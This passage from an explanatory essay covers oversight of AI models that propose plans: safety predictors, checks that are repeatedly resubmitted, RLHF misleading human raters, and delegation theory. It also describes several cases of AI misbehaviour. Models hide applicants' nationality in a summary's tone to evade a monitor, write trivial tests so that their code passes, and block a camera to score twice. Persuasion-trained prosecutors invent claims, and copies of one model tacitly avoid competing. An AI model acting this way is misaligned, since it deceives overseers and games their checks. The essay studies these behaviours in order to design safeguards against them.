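| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
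| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Blocking raised the safety score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but two of them completed noticeably less work. Advice alone made two of the models less safe. In several recorded cases, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to carry out what it had already prepared, and the evaluator then found a violation in two of those cases.

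The paper's sceptical title better fits its other test, which used simulated household tasks. In that test, blocking raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash, but lowered it for the other three models. Checking also multiplied the number of tokens the models processed by 6.3 on the digital tasks and by 3.2 on the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to predict whether each upcoming action in a recorded run, up to six actions ahead, would break a safety rule. Several models caught far fewer violations beyond the first action, yet their overall accuracy held up because most actions are harmless and a predictor scores well by labeling them harmless. An authority that looks only at accuracy could therefore trust a safety check that misses most violations. The metering plan would be a hard case for such a predictor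 because the plan's harm appears long after its adoption.

Better forecasts of single actions did not solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the predictor with a trial run of each action in a copy of the digital environment, Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. A trial run shows what one action does, but a sequence of acceptable actions can still end badly. The researchers also tried reversing the predictor's judgements, so that the rule blocked actions predicted to be safe. The safety score rose to 90.1, but the completion score fell sharply, to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

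### Sending a blocked plan back

A check that returns plans for revision also selects among them. Only plans that pass leave the loop, so each revision is another chance for a dangerous plan to become one the check misses.

Let $m$ be the chance that the check misses a dangerous plan, and $s$ the chance that a revised version of a blocked plan is still dangerous. Suppose the check judges each version afresh, passes every safe plan, and sets no limit on revisions. A dangerous plan gets through at once with probability $m$. Otherwise it goes back, and with probability $s$ the process starts over with another dangerous version. The chance $P$ that a dangerous plan eventually gets through therefore satisfies $P = m + (1-m)\,s\,P$, which gives

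$$P = \frac{m}{1-(1-m)\,s}$$

If a check misses 10% of dangerous plans and the authority permanently rejects every plan it blocks, 10% get through. If the authority allows repeated revisions and half of them remove the danger, 18% get through still dangerous. If only one revision in ten removes the danger, 53% do, even though the check still misses only 10% of dangerous plans on each review.

Feedback can raise or lower $s$. A proposer told that a clause gives the software permanent control might delete the clause, or might reword it so that the predictor doesn't recognise the same arrangement. It can arrive at such a rewording just by trying small changes until one passes.

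In one of the household tasks Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor blocked this and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though the hazard had not changed and its output mentioned that the strip was still live. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

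Discarding a blocked plan and drawing a new one from the baseline distribution is safer than revising it. If one in a million of the plans engineers write is dangerous, the replacement has the same chance of being dangerous, whereas a revision starts from a plan that somebody has just judged dangerous. The drawback is that the authority loses whatever was good in the blocked plan. If it allows revisions instead, it can limit the extra selection by allowing only two or three versions.

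### Convincing a person

The best-known experiment on whether training for approval exploits human blind spots is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using automatic stand-ins for the human judgements. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers and programs more correct. People accepted wrong answers about a story 41% to 47% of the time before this training and 65% to 70% of the time after it. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

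Later work casts doubt on how much of this was due to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only how plausible an answer sounded. In about 87% of cases, the model being trained saw too short an extract to work out the answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study and accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

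The dispute is useful to anyone who rewards a proposer for pleasing officials. Being right is a good way to convince a judge if the proposer can find out what is true and the judge can recognise it. If neither can, the proposer can only learn to be convincing. An official with an afternoon to assess a forecast of supply five years ahead is in a situation closer to the faulty experiment than to the corrected one.

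Approval is also a poor guard against things that a plan leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave six models chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. The models noticed 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented facts, but only 30% to 68% of missing premises, which human readers also found the hardest to spot. Training on approval would therefore tend to favour a metering plan that never mentions the cancellation fee over one that lies about it. (A proposer could also keep a good option off the menu altogether, and no amount of reading the other eight would reveal that.)

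Persuasion learned on a simulated audience can carry over to real people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model trained on a simulated audience's reactions wrote sales descriptions that real people preferred to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The advantage is modest, and the preference doesn't show that the descriptions misled anyone.

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect on honesty, though its audience was another language model. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models play the prosecutor in historical London trials. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three messages to persuade an AI juror to convict. When training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, prosecutors facing a sceptical juror went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. By the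 end of training, nearly every trial with a sceptical juror contained an invented claim, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one. So a chooser who is merely harder to convince may increase the pressure on the proposer to make things up.

Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from made-up claims. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training the prosecutor to recognise made-up claims did not reliably make it more honest.

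## Proposers with interests of their own

In most of the examples so far, the proposer had no stake in what the authority chose. Training or a long search was enough to fill the menu with versions of the metering plan. But a contractor who sells metering software wants a particular result, and a model may pick up preferences of its own in training. A proposer like this can study the officials' rule, work out which plans they would accept, and submit the one it likes best.

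### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose the authority's options differ only in how much control they give the metering software, on a scale where 0 is the present arrangement, with no software. The officials' ideal is 4, where the software reads the meters and recommends purchases. The vendor's ideal is 10, where the software controls everything permanently. Each side prefers options closer to its ideal.

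The vendor makes one offer, and the officials either accept it or keep what they have. They accept anything up to 8, because 8 is as close to 4 as 0 is. (If they would refuse an offer that was only equally good, the vendor could offer 7.9.) So the vendor offers 8, and the officials end up no better off than before, although they would have preferred anything between 0 and 8. In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this kind of power, known as *agenda control*. In their model, only a committee can propose a budget, and voters must either approve it or keep a fixed fallback.

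If the vendor now submits eight options, at 8, 8.2, 8.4 and so on up to 9.4, the officials still choose 8. They would also choose 8 from a thousand options if 8 were still the lowest, and the vendor has no reason to add a lower one.

The fallback matters much more than the length of the menu. If the present arrangement is so bad that the officials rank it equal to a point at −3, they will accept anything up to 11, and the vendor gets its ideal of 10. If the authority's own engineers have a modest plan at 3, the officials will accept nothing above 5, and the vendor has to offer 5. An argmax rule that must always pick something from the menu has no fallback, so the vendor can put every item at 10. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, also say that the chooser's ability to reject every proposal is crucial.

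The officials could also announce in advance that they will reject anything above 4. The vendor prefers 4 to 0, so it would then offer 4. But officials who receive an offer of 5 will be tempted to accept it, and a vendor who expects this will ignore the announcement. A program that applies a fixed rule is better suited to such a commitment. Even so, no rule can get the officials a plan at 4 if the vendor doesn't have one, and the officials may not know which plans exist.

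### Rules for plans the officials never see

Economists call this the delegation problem. A chooser who knows less than the proposer, and who can't pay for better proposals, decides in advance which proposals to permit. In Bengt Holmström's version, from the late 1970s, every option is always possible, but only the proposer knows which one suits the circumstances. He found that a proposer whose preferences are closer to the chooser's should get more freedom, at least when the permitted options form an unbroken range. Later work found exceptions when the best set of permitted options has gaps.

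Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, studied a version closer to the water authority's position, in which the chooser can check the proposed project but never sees the others that the proposer could have put forward. Their original question was about mergers. Suppose one possible merger would raise a firm's profit by 10 and cost consumers 2, while another would raise its profit by 6 and benefit consumers by 5. If the regulator approves any merger with a positive total gain, the firm will propose the first, for a total gain of 8. If the regulator also insists that consumers must not lose, the firm will propose the second, for a total gain of 11. But if only the first merger is available, the stricter rule blocks it and society loses the gain of 8.

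Armstrong and Vickers show that if the proposer sometimes has a choice of projects, the best rule forbids some that the chooser would be glad to have. The chooser loses almost nothing by rejecting a project that is barely worthwhile, and the proposer will sometimes switch to another permitted project, which is usually worth much more to the chooser. The argument is stronger for projects the proposer likes very much, because it may have passed over more alternatives in favor of them. The standard a project must meet should therefore rise with the proposer's own gain.

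Under fairly general conditions, the rule should also permit a smaller share of projects when the proposer has more to choose from. A human contractor might have three workable plans, but a model that has written a million drafts almost certainly has one that meets a lenient standard and also serves its own preferences. The authority should therefore set a higher standard for the model than for the contractor.

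### Half of the best option

In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) asked how much a chooser loses by relying on a proposer with its own interests. The proposer draws $n$ options at random from a distribution. Each option is worth $x \ge 0$ to the chooser and $y \ge 0$ to the proposer. The proposer submits one option, and the chooser accepts or rejects it. If the chooser rejects it, both get zero.

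The chooser sets a threshold $\theta$ and accepts any proposal worth at least $\theta$ to it. With a suitable threshold, the chooser expects at least half of what it would get by examining all $n$ options and taking its favourite. This is true whatever the proposer wants, even if the proposer prefers the options the chooser likes least.

A short argument shows why. Set $\theta$ so that the best of the $n$ options has an even chance of reaching it. Half the time at least one option passes, and then the chooser gets at least $\theta$. It may also get something extra. If option $i$ passes and no other does, the proposer has nothing else to submit, so the chooser receives the full excess $x_i-\theta$. The chance that all the others fail is at least one half, and it doesn't depend on $x_i$. Writing $(x_i-\theta)^+$ for the excess, or zero if the option fails, and $x_*$ for the best of the $n$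 values,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff}] \ge \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\theta)^+\big] \ge \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[x_*]$$

The last step holds because $x_*$ is never more than $\theta$ plus the sum of the excesses.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg reached the result through *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take each one or give it up for good. A prophet who could see all the prizes in advance would take the largest. In 1984 Ester Samuel-Cahn proved that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half as much as the prophet. If the proposer's options are listed in its order of preference, it will submit the first one that passes the threshold, just as the gambler does.

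The guarantee rises to $1-1/e$, or about 63%, if $x$ and $y$ are independent and vary continuously. It approaches 74.5% as $n$ grows if the chooser can also observe $y$ and set a higher standard for options that the proposer likes more, as Armstrong and Vickers recommend.

These are worst-case figures, and a threshold often does much better. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the proposer has nine options. The table gives the chooser's average payoff when the proposer's preferences are unrelated to the chooser's and when they are exactly opposed:

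| Rule | Unrelated preferences | Opposed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Accept $x$ of at least 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Accept $x$ of at least 0.926 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Examine all nine oneself | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The 0.82 comes from multiplying the 96% chance that at least one option passes by 0.85, the average value of options that do. A threshold of 0.7 is almost exactly the best one for a proposer with unrelated preferences. Against the same proposer, the proof's threshold of 0.926 is slightly worse than having no rule, because half the time nothing passes. It guarantees half of the best value under any distribution, but officials who know the distribution should usually calculate their own threshold.

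### What the guarantee needs

This theorem is attractive for AI proposers because it doesn't require anyone to know the model's preferences. A developer who suspects a hidden preference but can't identify it could still use a threshold. The theorem's other conditions are harder to meet.

The officials need to know $n$. Suppose they set a threshold of 0.7 for nine options, but the model has only two. About half the time neither passes, and their average payoff is 0.43, less than if they had accepted whatever the model proposed. If the model has instead compared a million drafts, something always passes, but they get only 0.85 from a model with unrelated preferences and barely more than 0.70 from an opposed one. A threshold of 0.9999 would have been much better, since about a hundred of the million drafts would still have passed. An authority that runs the model itself can count the drafts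 the model writes out, which it couldn't do with a contractor, but it can't count alternatives the model considers without writing them down.

The officials also need to know how the plans' values are distributed. If no feasible plan is worth more than 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 rejects them all. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in their reading list, *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, that with a single proposer, no rule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee any fixed share of the best value. The officials might learn the distribution from earlier proposals, and the list includes a 2024 paper with methods for doing so. But a proposer that cares about later decisions has a reason to hold back its good plans at first, so that the officials come to expect little and set a low threshold.

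The model also assumes that the proposer finds its options by chance. If the proposer can only pick its favourite from nine baseline drafts, the earlier bound for menus applies, and even a strong preference for control does little harm. But a capable AI model can design a plan that just meets the threshold and gives the software as much control as the threshold allows. The officials then get only $\theta$, as they did when the vendor offered 8.

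They must be able to observe $x$ as well. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020) defend this assumption in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, which extends the guarantee to choices of several options at once, such as hiring a team. They point out that many proposals come with evidence that is easy to verify, such as a job applicant's CV. An employer can check a CV in a day, but nobody can check a five-year forecast that quickly, so a plan that the predictor overrates will pass the threshold.

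Finally, the theorem concerns average value, and it treats adopting nothing as the worst possible outcome. The threshold excludes plans that the officials can see would be disastrous, because they give those plans a low $x$, but they may leave some harms out of $x$. If 1% of the plans they accept have a hidden harm of 100 on the scale of the table, the average payoff from the 0.7 threshold falls from 0.82 to about −0.14, and they would do better to adopt nothing. A stricter threshold can make this worse if control improves the forecast. In the made-up five-year forecasts from earlier, a threshold of 80% would reject leak repair and accept the metering plan.

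### When checking is expensive or impossible

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the proposer reports $x$ truthfully. The chooser can pay an inspection cost $c_i$ to learn the real value $X_i$ of option $i$, or adopt an option without inspecting it.

A proposer with interests of its own can still be very useful. Suppose that only one of a hundred plans works, that it is worth 1, and that each inspection costs 0.01. Officials who search alone need about 50 inspections on average, which uses up half the plan's value. If they instead ask for one proposal and adopt it only if it passes inspection, the proposer gains nothing by submitting a plan that fails, so it submits the one that works and they pay for one inspection. If an inspection costs more than any plan is worth, the officials should adopt the plan with the best average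 record without inspecting it.

Neither method is reliable alone, but Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the better of the two is never too far from the best possible rule, provided that consulting the proposer is free. They prove that no rule can be worth more than

$$\max_i \mathbb{E}[X_i] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\,(X_i-c_i)^+\Big]$$

Adopting the plan with the best average without inspecting it yields the first term. The threshold argument above, applied to value minus inspection cost, shows that asking for one proposal and inspecting it yields at least half of the second term. If the two methods yield $A$ and $B$, the best rule yields at most $A+2B$, which is at most three times the larger of them. The factor falls from 3 to 2 if every inspection costs the same.

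The comparison here is with the best rule under these conditions, not with officials who can see every value without inspection costs. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of what such officials would get. The model also treats the cost of inspecting each plan as given, but a proposer that writes the plans can influence that cost, for example by spreading the purchasing terms across two hundred pages.

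If nobody can inspect values at all, the officials can only decide in advance which kinds of plan to permit. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study this case in *Simple Delegated Choice*. They assume the proposer values each action at its worth to the chooser plus a known bias, such as the profit a vendor makes on it.

In one example, there are $n$ actions, each of which has a 1-in-$n$ chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless. The proposer's biases are so large and so different that it always picks the permitted action with the largest bias. Whatever the officials permit, they get about $1/n$ on average. For eight actions this is about 0.13, compared with about 0.66 if the officials could see the values and choose. If the values are independent, a rule that permits every action up to some level of bias gets at least a third of what the best list of permitted actions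 would get. In practice, such a rule could be a spending limit or a cap on the length of contracts.

Such rules suit an authority that can read a contract's length but can't judge a forecast. But to use them, the authority has to know the proposer's bias. People usually know how a vendor makes money, but they may not know what a model prefers, so the authority would have to guess which features the model might favour, such as access that nobody can revoke, and limit those.

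### Good plans left off the menu

A proposer can also mislead the officials without saying anything false, by leaving out the plans it doesn't want them to choose. Guo and Shmaya study a proposer that can hide projects but can't invent them. They measure the chooser's *regret*, which is the value of the best available project minus the expected value of what the chooser gets, and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

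Suppose the metering plan is worth 1 to the vendor and ½ to the officials, and the vendor may also have a repair plan worth 0 to it and 1 to them. If the officials always accept the metering plan, the vendor hides the repair plan and their regret is ½. If they always reject it, their regret is also ½ when it is the only plan available. Letting the vendor submit more plans at once doesn't reduce this worst-case regret if the officials' rule is deterministic. The officials can get the vendor to reveal the repair plan, and then choose it, only if they reject the metering plan when it is submitted alone.

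A lottery does better. If the metering plan arrives alone, the officials accept it with probability ½. If both plans arrive, they pick each with probability ½. The vendor expects ½ either way, so it loses nothing by revealing the repair plan, and the officials' regret falls to ¼ in both cases. Two proposals are enough to get this benefit: the one the proposer likes best and the one the chooser likes best. So a longer menu can help against an interested proposer, but only if the officials sometimes choose a plan they like less and sometimes reject the only good plan they have. They also have to know how much the proposer likes each plan, or they can't set the odds so that it has nothing to lose. (If the proposer may submit only one option, lotteries don't improve the worst-case share of one half, as Bechtel and Dughmi show.)

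Guo and Shmaya also describe a much simpler remedy for a chooser who is nearly certain how many projects exist. If there are three, the chooser can refuse to adopt any until it has seen all three, and then take its favourite. Asking a model for eight plans doesn't have the same effect, because the model can easily write eight that serve its own interests and leave out the rest. The authority would need every draft, which it can get by running the model itself and saving them all. A separate program could then forecast each draft's result, so that the model would not control which drafts reached the menu. This would not reveal plans that the model never wrote down, and ranking so many drafts by forecast would bring back the long search that the short menu was meant to avoid.

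### Rival proposers and copies of one model

Competition among proposers can greatly reduce how much the officials need to know. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, consider several proposers, each of which has its own options and gains only if the chooser adopts its proposal. If the proposers know each other's options, the chooser can take the best proposal and be sure it is worth at least as much as the second-best proposer's best option. Suppose the best plans of three vendors are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the officials. The first vendor will submit the plan it likes most among those worth more than 0.8, because a plan worth less could lose to the second vendor's.

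If the nine options from the table are divided among three such vendors, the officials get at least 0.77 on average, even if every vendor's preferences are opposed to theirs. The officials don't need a threshold or any knowledge of the distribution.

The officials are guaranteed only as much value as the second-best proposer can offer. If one proposer's best plan is worth 0.9 and the next proposer's is worth 0.4, the officials can count on only 0.4. An authority that set a very capable model against a much weaker one would therefore be guaranteed much less than the stronger model could offer.

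Competition can also fail if the proposers don't know what options the others have. Suppose ten vendors each have an honest plan that would certainly win and earn the vendor 5, and a self-serving plan that would earn it 100 if chosen. If all ten submit self-serving plans and can't tell which the officials will prefer, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning and expects 10. A vendor that switched to its honest plan would expect only 5, so nobody switches. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when interests conflict strongly enough, all the proposers may submit the options that are worst for the chooser. The chooser can do better if it also knows how each proposer's options are distributed. Hajiaghayi and Shin cite a 2025 result in which the chooser's share of the best value then approaches 100% as the number of similar proposers grows.

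All of this assumes that a proposer gets nothing when a rival wins, which may be false for copies of one AI model. Two vendors who earn money only from their own contracts would undercut each other, moving their offers on the scale of control from 8 down towards the officials' ideal of 4. Two copies of a model that prefers outcomes close to 10 have no reason to do this, because if one offered 7 and the other 8, the officials would choose 7, which both copies like less. They don't need to communicate to avoid it, because the same model given the same task will tend to make the same offer. Three copies with three drafts each then amount to a single proposer with nine drafts, and without a threshold the officials' average drops from at least 0.77 to 0.50, or to 0.10 if the model's preferences are opposed to theirs.

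Copies would compete if each one cared only about having its own plan adopted. Developers could try to create this motive by rewarding each copy when the officials choose its plan. But that is the training loop described earlier, which reinforces any plan the officials choose, including those they choose because of their mistakes.

Two proposers that care only about the outcome will still compete if they want opposite things. Suppose a second model's ideal is −5, so it wants as little software as possible. When the first model offers 8, the second can win by offering 1, which is closer to 4. The first then does better by offering 6.9, and the offers close in on 4 from both sides. Models from different companies might differ in this way, but if the companies trained them on similar forecasts, both ideals may well lie above 4.

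## Training a proposer without rewarding outcomes

Unlike a vendor, whose interests are already formed when it comes to the authority, a model gets most of its tendencies from training, so its developers can try to avoid creating harmful ones. In the earlier examples, training rewarded good forecasts or good results, and so favoured the metering plan. Developers who give up both rewards could instead train the model on plans that engineers have already written, or on an overseer's opinion of each new plan. A third proposal is to train a forecaster on a fixed body of evidence and never reward it for what its forecasts bring about.

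### Imitating engineers' plans

To train by imitation, developers collect engineers' past plans and adjust the model so that it is more likely to write those plans. Nobody scores the model's own drafts, so training doesn't favor the metering plan for its good forecast. If the imitation is exact, the model writes dangerous plans only as often as engineers do, which was once in a million plans in the earlier examples. But its plans are also only about as good as the engineers', however quickly it writes them.

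Developers can't confirm that rate from the training loss, which measures how improbable the engineers' plans are under the model. Suppose that 99% of the model's drafts follow the engineers' distribution exactly and the other 1% are dangerous. The model then assigns each of the engineers' plans about 99% of the probability it should. This raises the loss by $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats, over a whole two-hundred-page document, so training would barely correct a model that writes dangerous plans 10,000 times too often. Developers could detect this problem by reading 500 drafts, about five of which would be dangerous. But to tell a rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million, they would have to read several hundred thousand.

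A model might write too many such plans because it has learned from more than just engineers' archives. Language models usually start from a huge sample of human writing, in which plenty of people lie, cling to their positions or try to take over. In the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and his co-authors warned that ordinary human instincts for self-preservation could be dangerous in an AI with superhuman abilities. They thought an AI might gain such abilities even if it only imitates human goals, by running many copies of itself and exchanging information quickly. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, suggest that imitated drives could explain some misbehaviour that does nothing for the user, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI system. Not everyone expects a catastrophe from this. Michael Cohen, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, also wrote *Imitation learning is probably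 existentially safe* with Marcus Hutter.

Prompting can move even a faithful imitator away from ordinary plans. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 in the archive comes with a note calling it the most successful in the utility's history, and that one dangerous plan in ten has such a note. If an official asks for a plan that would earn that description, the model writes what such plans look like. The dangerous share of its drafts is then

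$$q(D \mid \text{note}) = q(D) \cdot \frac{q(\text{note} \mid D)}{q(\text{note})} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \cdot \frac{0.1}{0.0001} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

One sentence in the prompt has supplied 10 bits of selection, and a menu of eight plans now includes a dangerous one 0.8% of the time. The increase can't exceed a factor of 10,000 in this example, because the note's frequency is 1 in 10,000. Asking for a sound, ordinary plan is therefore much safer than asking for the best plan anyone has ever written.

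The archive may also favour successful plans. If the authority files only the plans that worked, or adds the model's own successful plans each year, imitating the archive becomes the training loop described earlier. Developers can avoid the second problem by closing the archive before they first deploy the model.

### Approval before the results

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents", which would take the action their overseer would rate most highly rather than the one they expected to have the best results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), and tested it at Google DeepMind. The training is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

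Suppose a model proposes one plan in spring and another in autumn, and each gets a score. Repairing leaks in spring scores 0.7 and leads to an autumn plan that scores 0.6. Automating the meters in spring scores 0.6, but it allows an autumn plan that scores 0.9, in which the software also makes emergency purchases. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the spring plan with both scores, so it favours automation by 1.5 to 1.3. MONA favours the repairs because it credits the spring plan only with its own score.

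In general, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its action at step $i$ maximises the expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces this with

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what the step leads to, of how much it improves later prospects. If she understands why automated meters would help in the autumn, she can raise the spring plan's score, and automation may still win. The model still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to her.

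Farquhar and colleagues prove that this can work at least as well as imitating an expert. If the approval equals what the expert would go on to achieve from that point, a perfectly trained MONA agent's expected total reward is at least as high as the expert's. They also show that, at each step, the agent can gain by influencing the present state and the present reward, including the approval, but not by influencing later states or rewards. It therefore has no incentive to act in spring to set up something it wants in autumn, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its spring plan.

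### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues built small tasks in which an agent could cheat by combining two or more steps. They compared two training methods that used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In one task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but far too simple tests, such as ones that all had the same right answer. Its programs passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs. This result held over ten training runs with each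 method. However, the researchers had first told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

In another task, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone whether to lend. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When it described her as English, the model wrote of "very little disposable income". The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the model scored higher than was possible without using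 nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

The researchers accidentally ran one version that rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The model still hid the information in its tone, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. So the monitor isn't why the model concealed what it was doing.

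The last task was a simple grid in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. Each block adds 1 point and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that obstructs the camera can score twice, which raises its total if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves. An agent that planned far ahead learned to obstruct the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. Adding errors to the approval made the MONA agent less reliable at the task. A somewhat longer planning horizon restored good performance without the cheating, but too long a horizon brought the cheating back.

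A fourth environment showed no difference between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and they could have earned more by taking turns winning at a very low price. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tried several ways of sharing their bidding limits, including hiding them in the size of an opening bid, but went back to bidding up to the limit, as the MONA agents did.

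These experiments show that a particular kind of cheating can arise and that MONA removes the reward for it. It doesn't remove the reward for cheating within one step, such as writing a program that just stores the answers its tests expect. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would be rewarded. They published the code for the grid, but details of how they trained the language models remain proprietary.

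### How results return through the overseer

In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results. A frozen copy of the model finished each application, and the success of its decision determined the approval for the summary. The tone of the summaries again reflected the applicant's nationality, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. The training was as short-sighted as before, but the approval now rewarded anything that led to a good decision, including things no overseer had noticed.

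A human overseer could bring results back more slowly. Suppose that each year an official compares her ratings with how the adopted plans turned out, and moves her rating of each kind of plan a fifth of the way towards its results:

$$A_{t+1} = 0.8\,A_t + 0.2\,R$$

where $A_t$ is her rating in year $t$ and $R$ is the average result. After ten years, her original view makes up only 11% of the rating. She still rates every plan before its own results are known, yet the training has become outcome-based with a delay. In the made-up forecasts from earlier, the version of the metering plan that nobody could cancel had slightly better results than the one that officials could. Her ratings would come to favour it even if she never noticed the difference.

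She can still learn from experience, either by asking why a plan worked and giving credit only for reasons she understands, or by studying projects that the model had no part in. But she shouldn't approve a kind of plan simply because the last one succeeded.

Asking the authority's predictor for help is faster but just as risky. If the official reads the forecast for each plan before she rates it, the proposer again learns to write plans that get good forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a prediction market as the overseer. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly expect a good decision and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. The authority can still use the predictor to choose from the finished menu, but it has to keep the forecasts out of the ratings that train the proposer.

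They rank six ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help if she had to finish the task herself. The riskiest is to watch the whole task play out and calculate rewards as in ordinary reinforcement learning, which leaves no benefit. They expect it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful a step is, assuming the agent will continue the task but without seeing what it does next. She can then approve steps she couldn't follow up herself, as long as she understands their purpose.

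The water authority's protection depends heavily on the size of each step. If a model writes a two-hundred-page plan and receives one rating, the whole plan is a single step, so MONA's short-sightedness doesn't remove any incentive to coordinate across sections, and the rating is the only protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The official could rate the technical design before the model writes the purchasing terms, and rate those before it writes the cancellation clause. Training would then give the model no incentive to put something in the design that only becomes useful in the contract. The model could still write a single misleading clause, and a tendency from earlier training could survive.

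MONA also gives up good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so MONA would probably never have taught it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was unnecessary for the systems of the day and meant it for much more capable ones.

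### A forecaster with no stake in the results

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter rule to a different component. The core of their Scientist AI is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given some context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed set of data. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

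The training data separate claims from facts. If a vendor promises in a brochure that officials can switch off its software at any time, the data record only that the vendor made this promise. A second learned model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the data. One of them must be that the promise is true, and another might be that the vendor wanted the contract. The Predictor then assigns each statement a probability. This is meant to stop the Predictor from repeating what people say or adopting the goals they express.

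The Predictor's training is *consequence-invariant*, which means developers may not reward, rank or select a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The rule also covers the choice between saved checkpoints and would rule out the monthly product tests described earlier. It is stricter than MONA, in which the overseer approves a step for what she expects it to lead to, because it bans rewards for predicted consequences as well as real ones. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of publishing its own forecasts. Developers can also add later events to a new dataset and train a new Predictor on it, provided they treat those events as evidence and not as a score.

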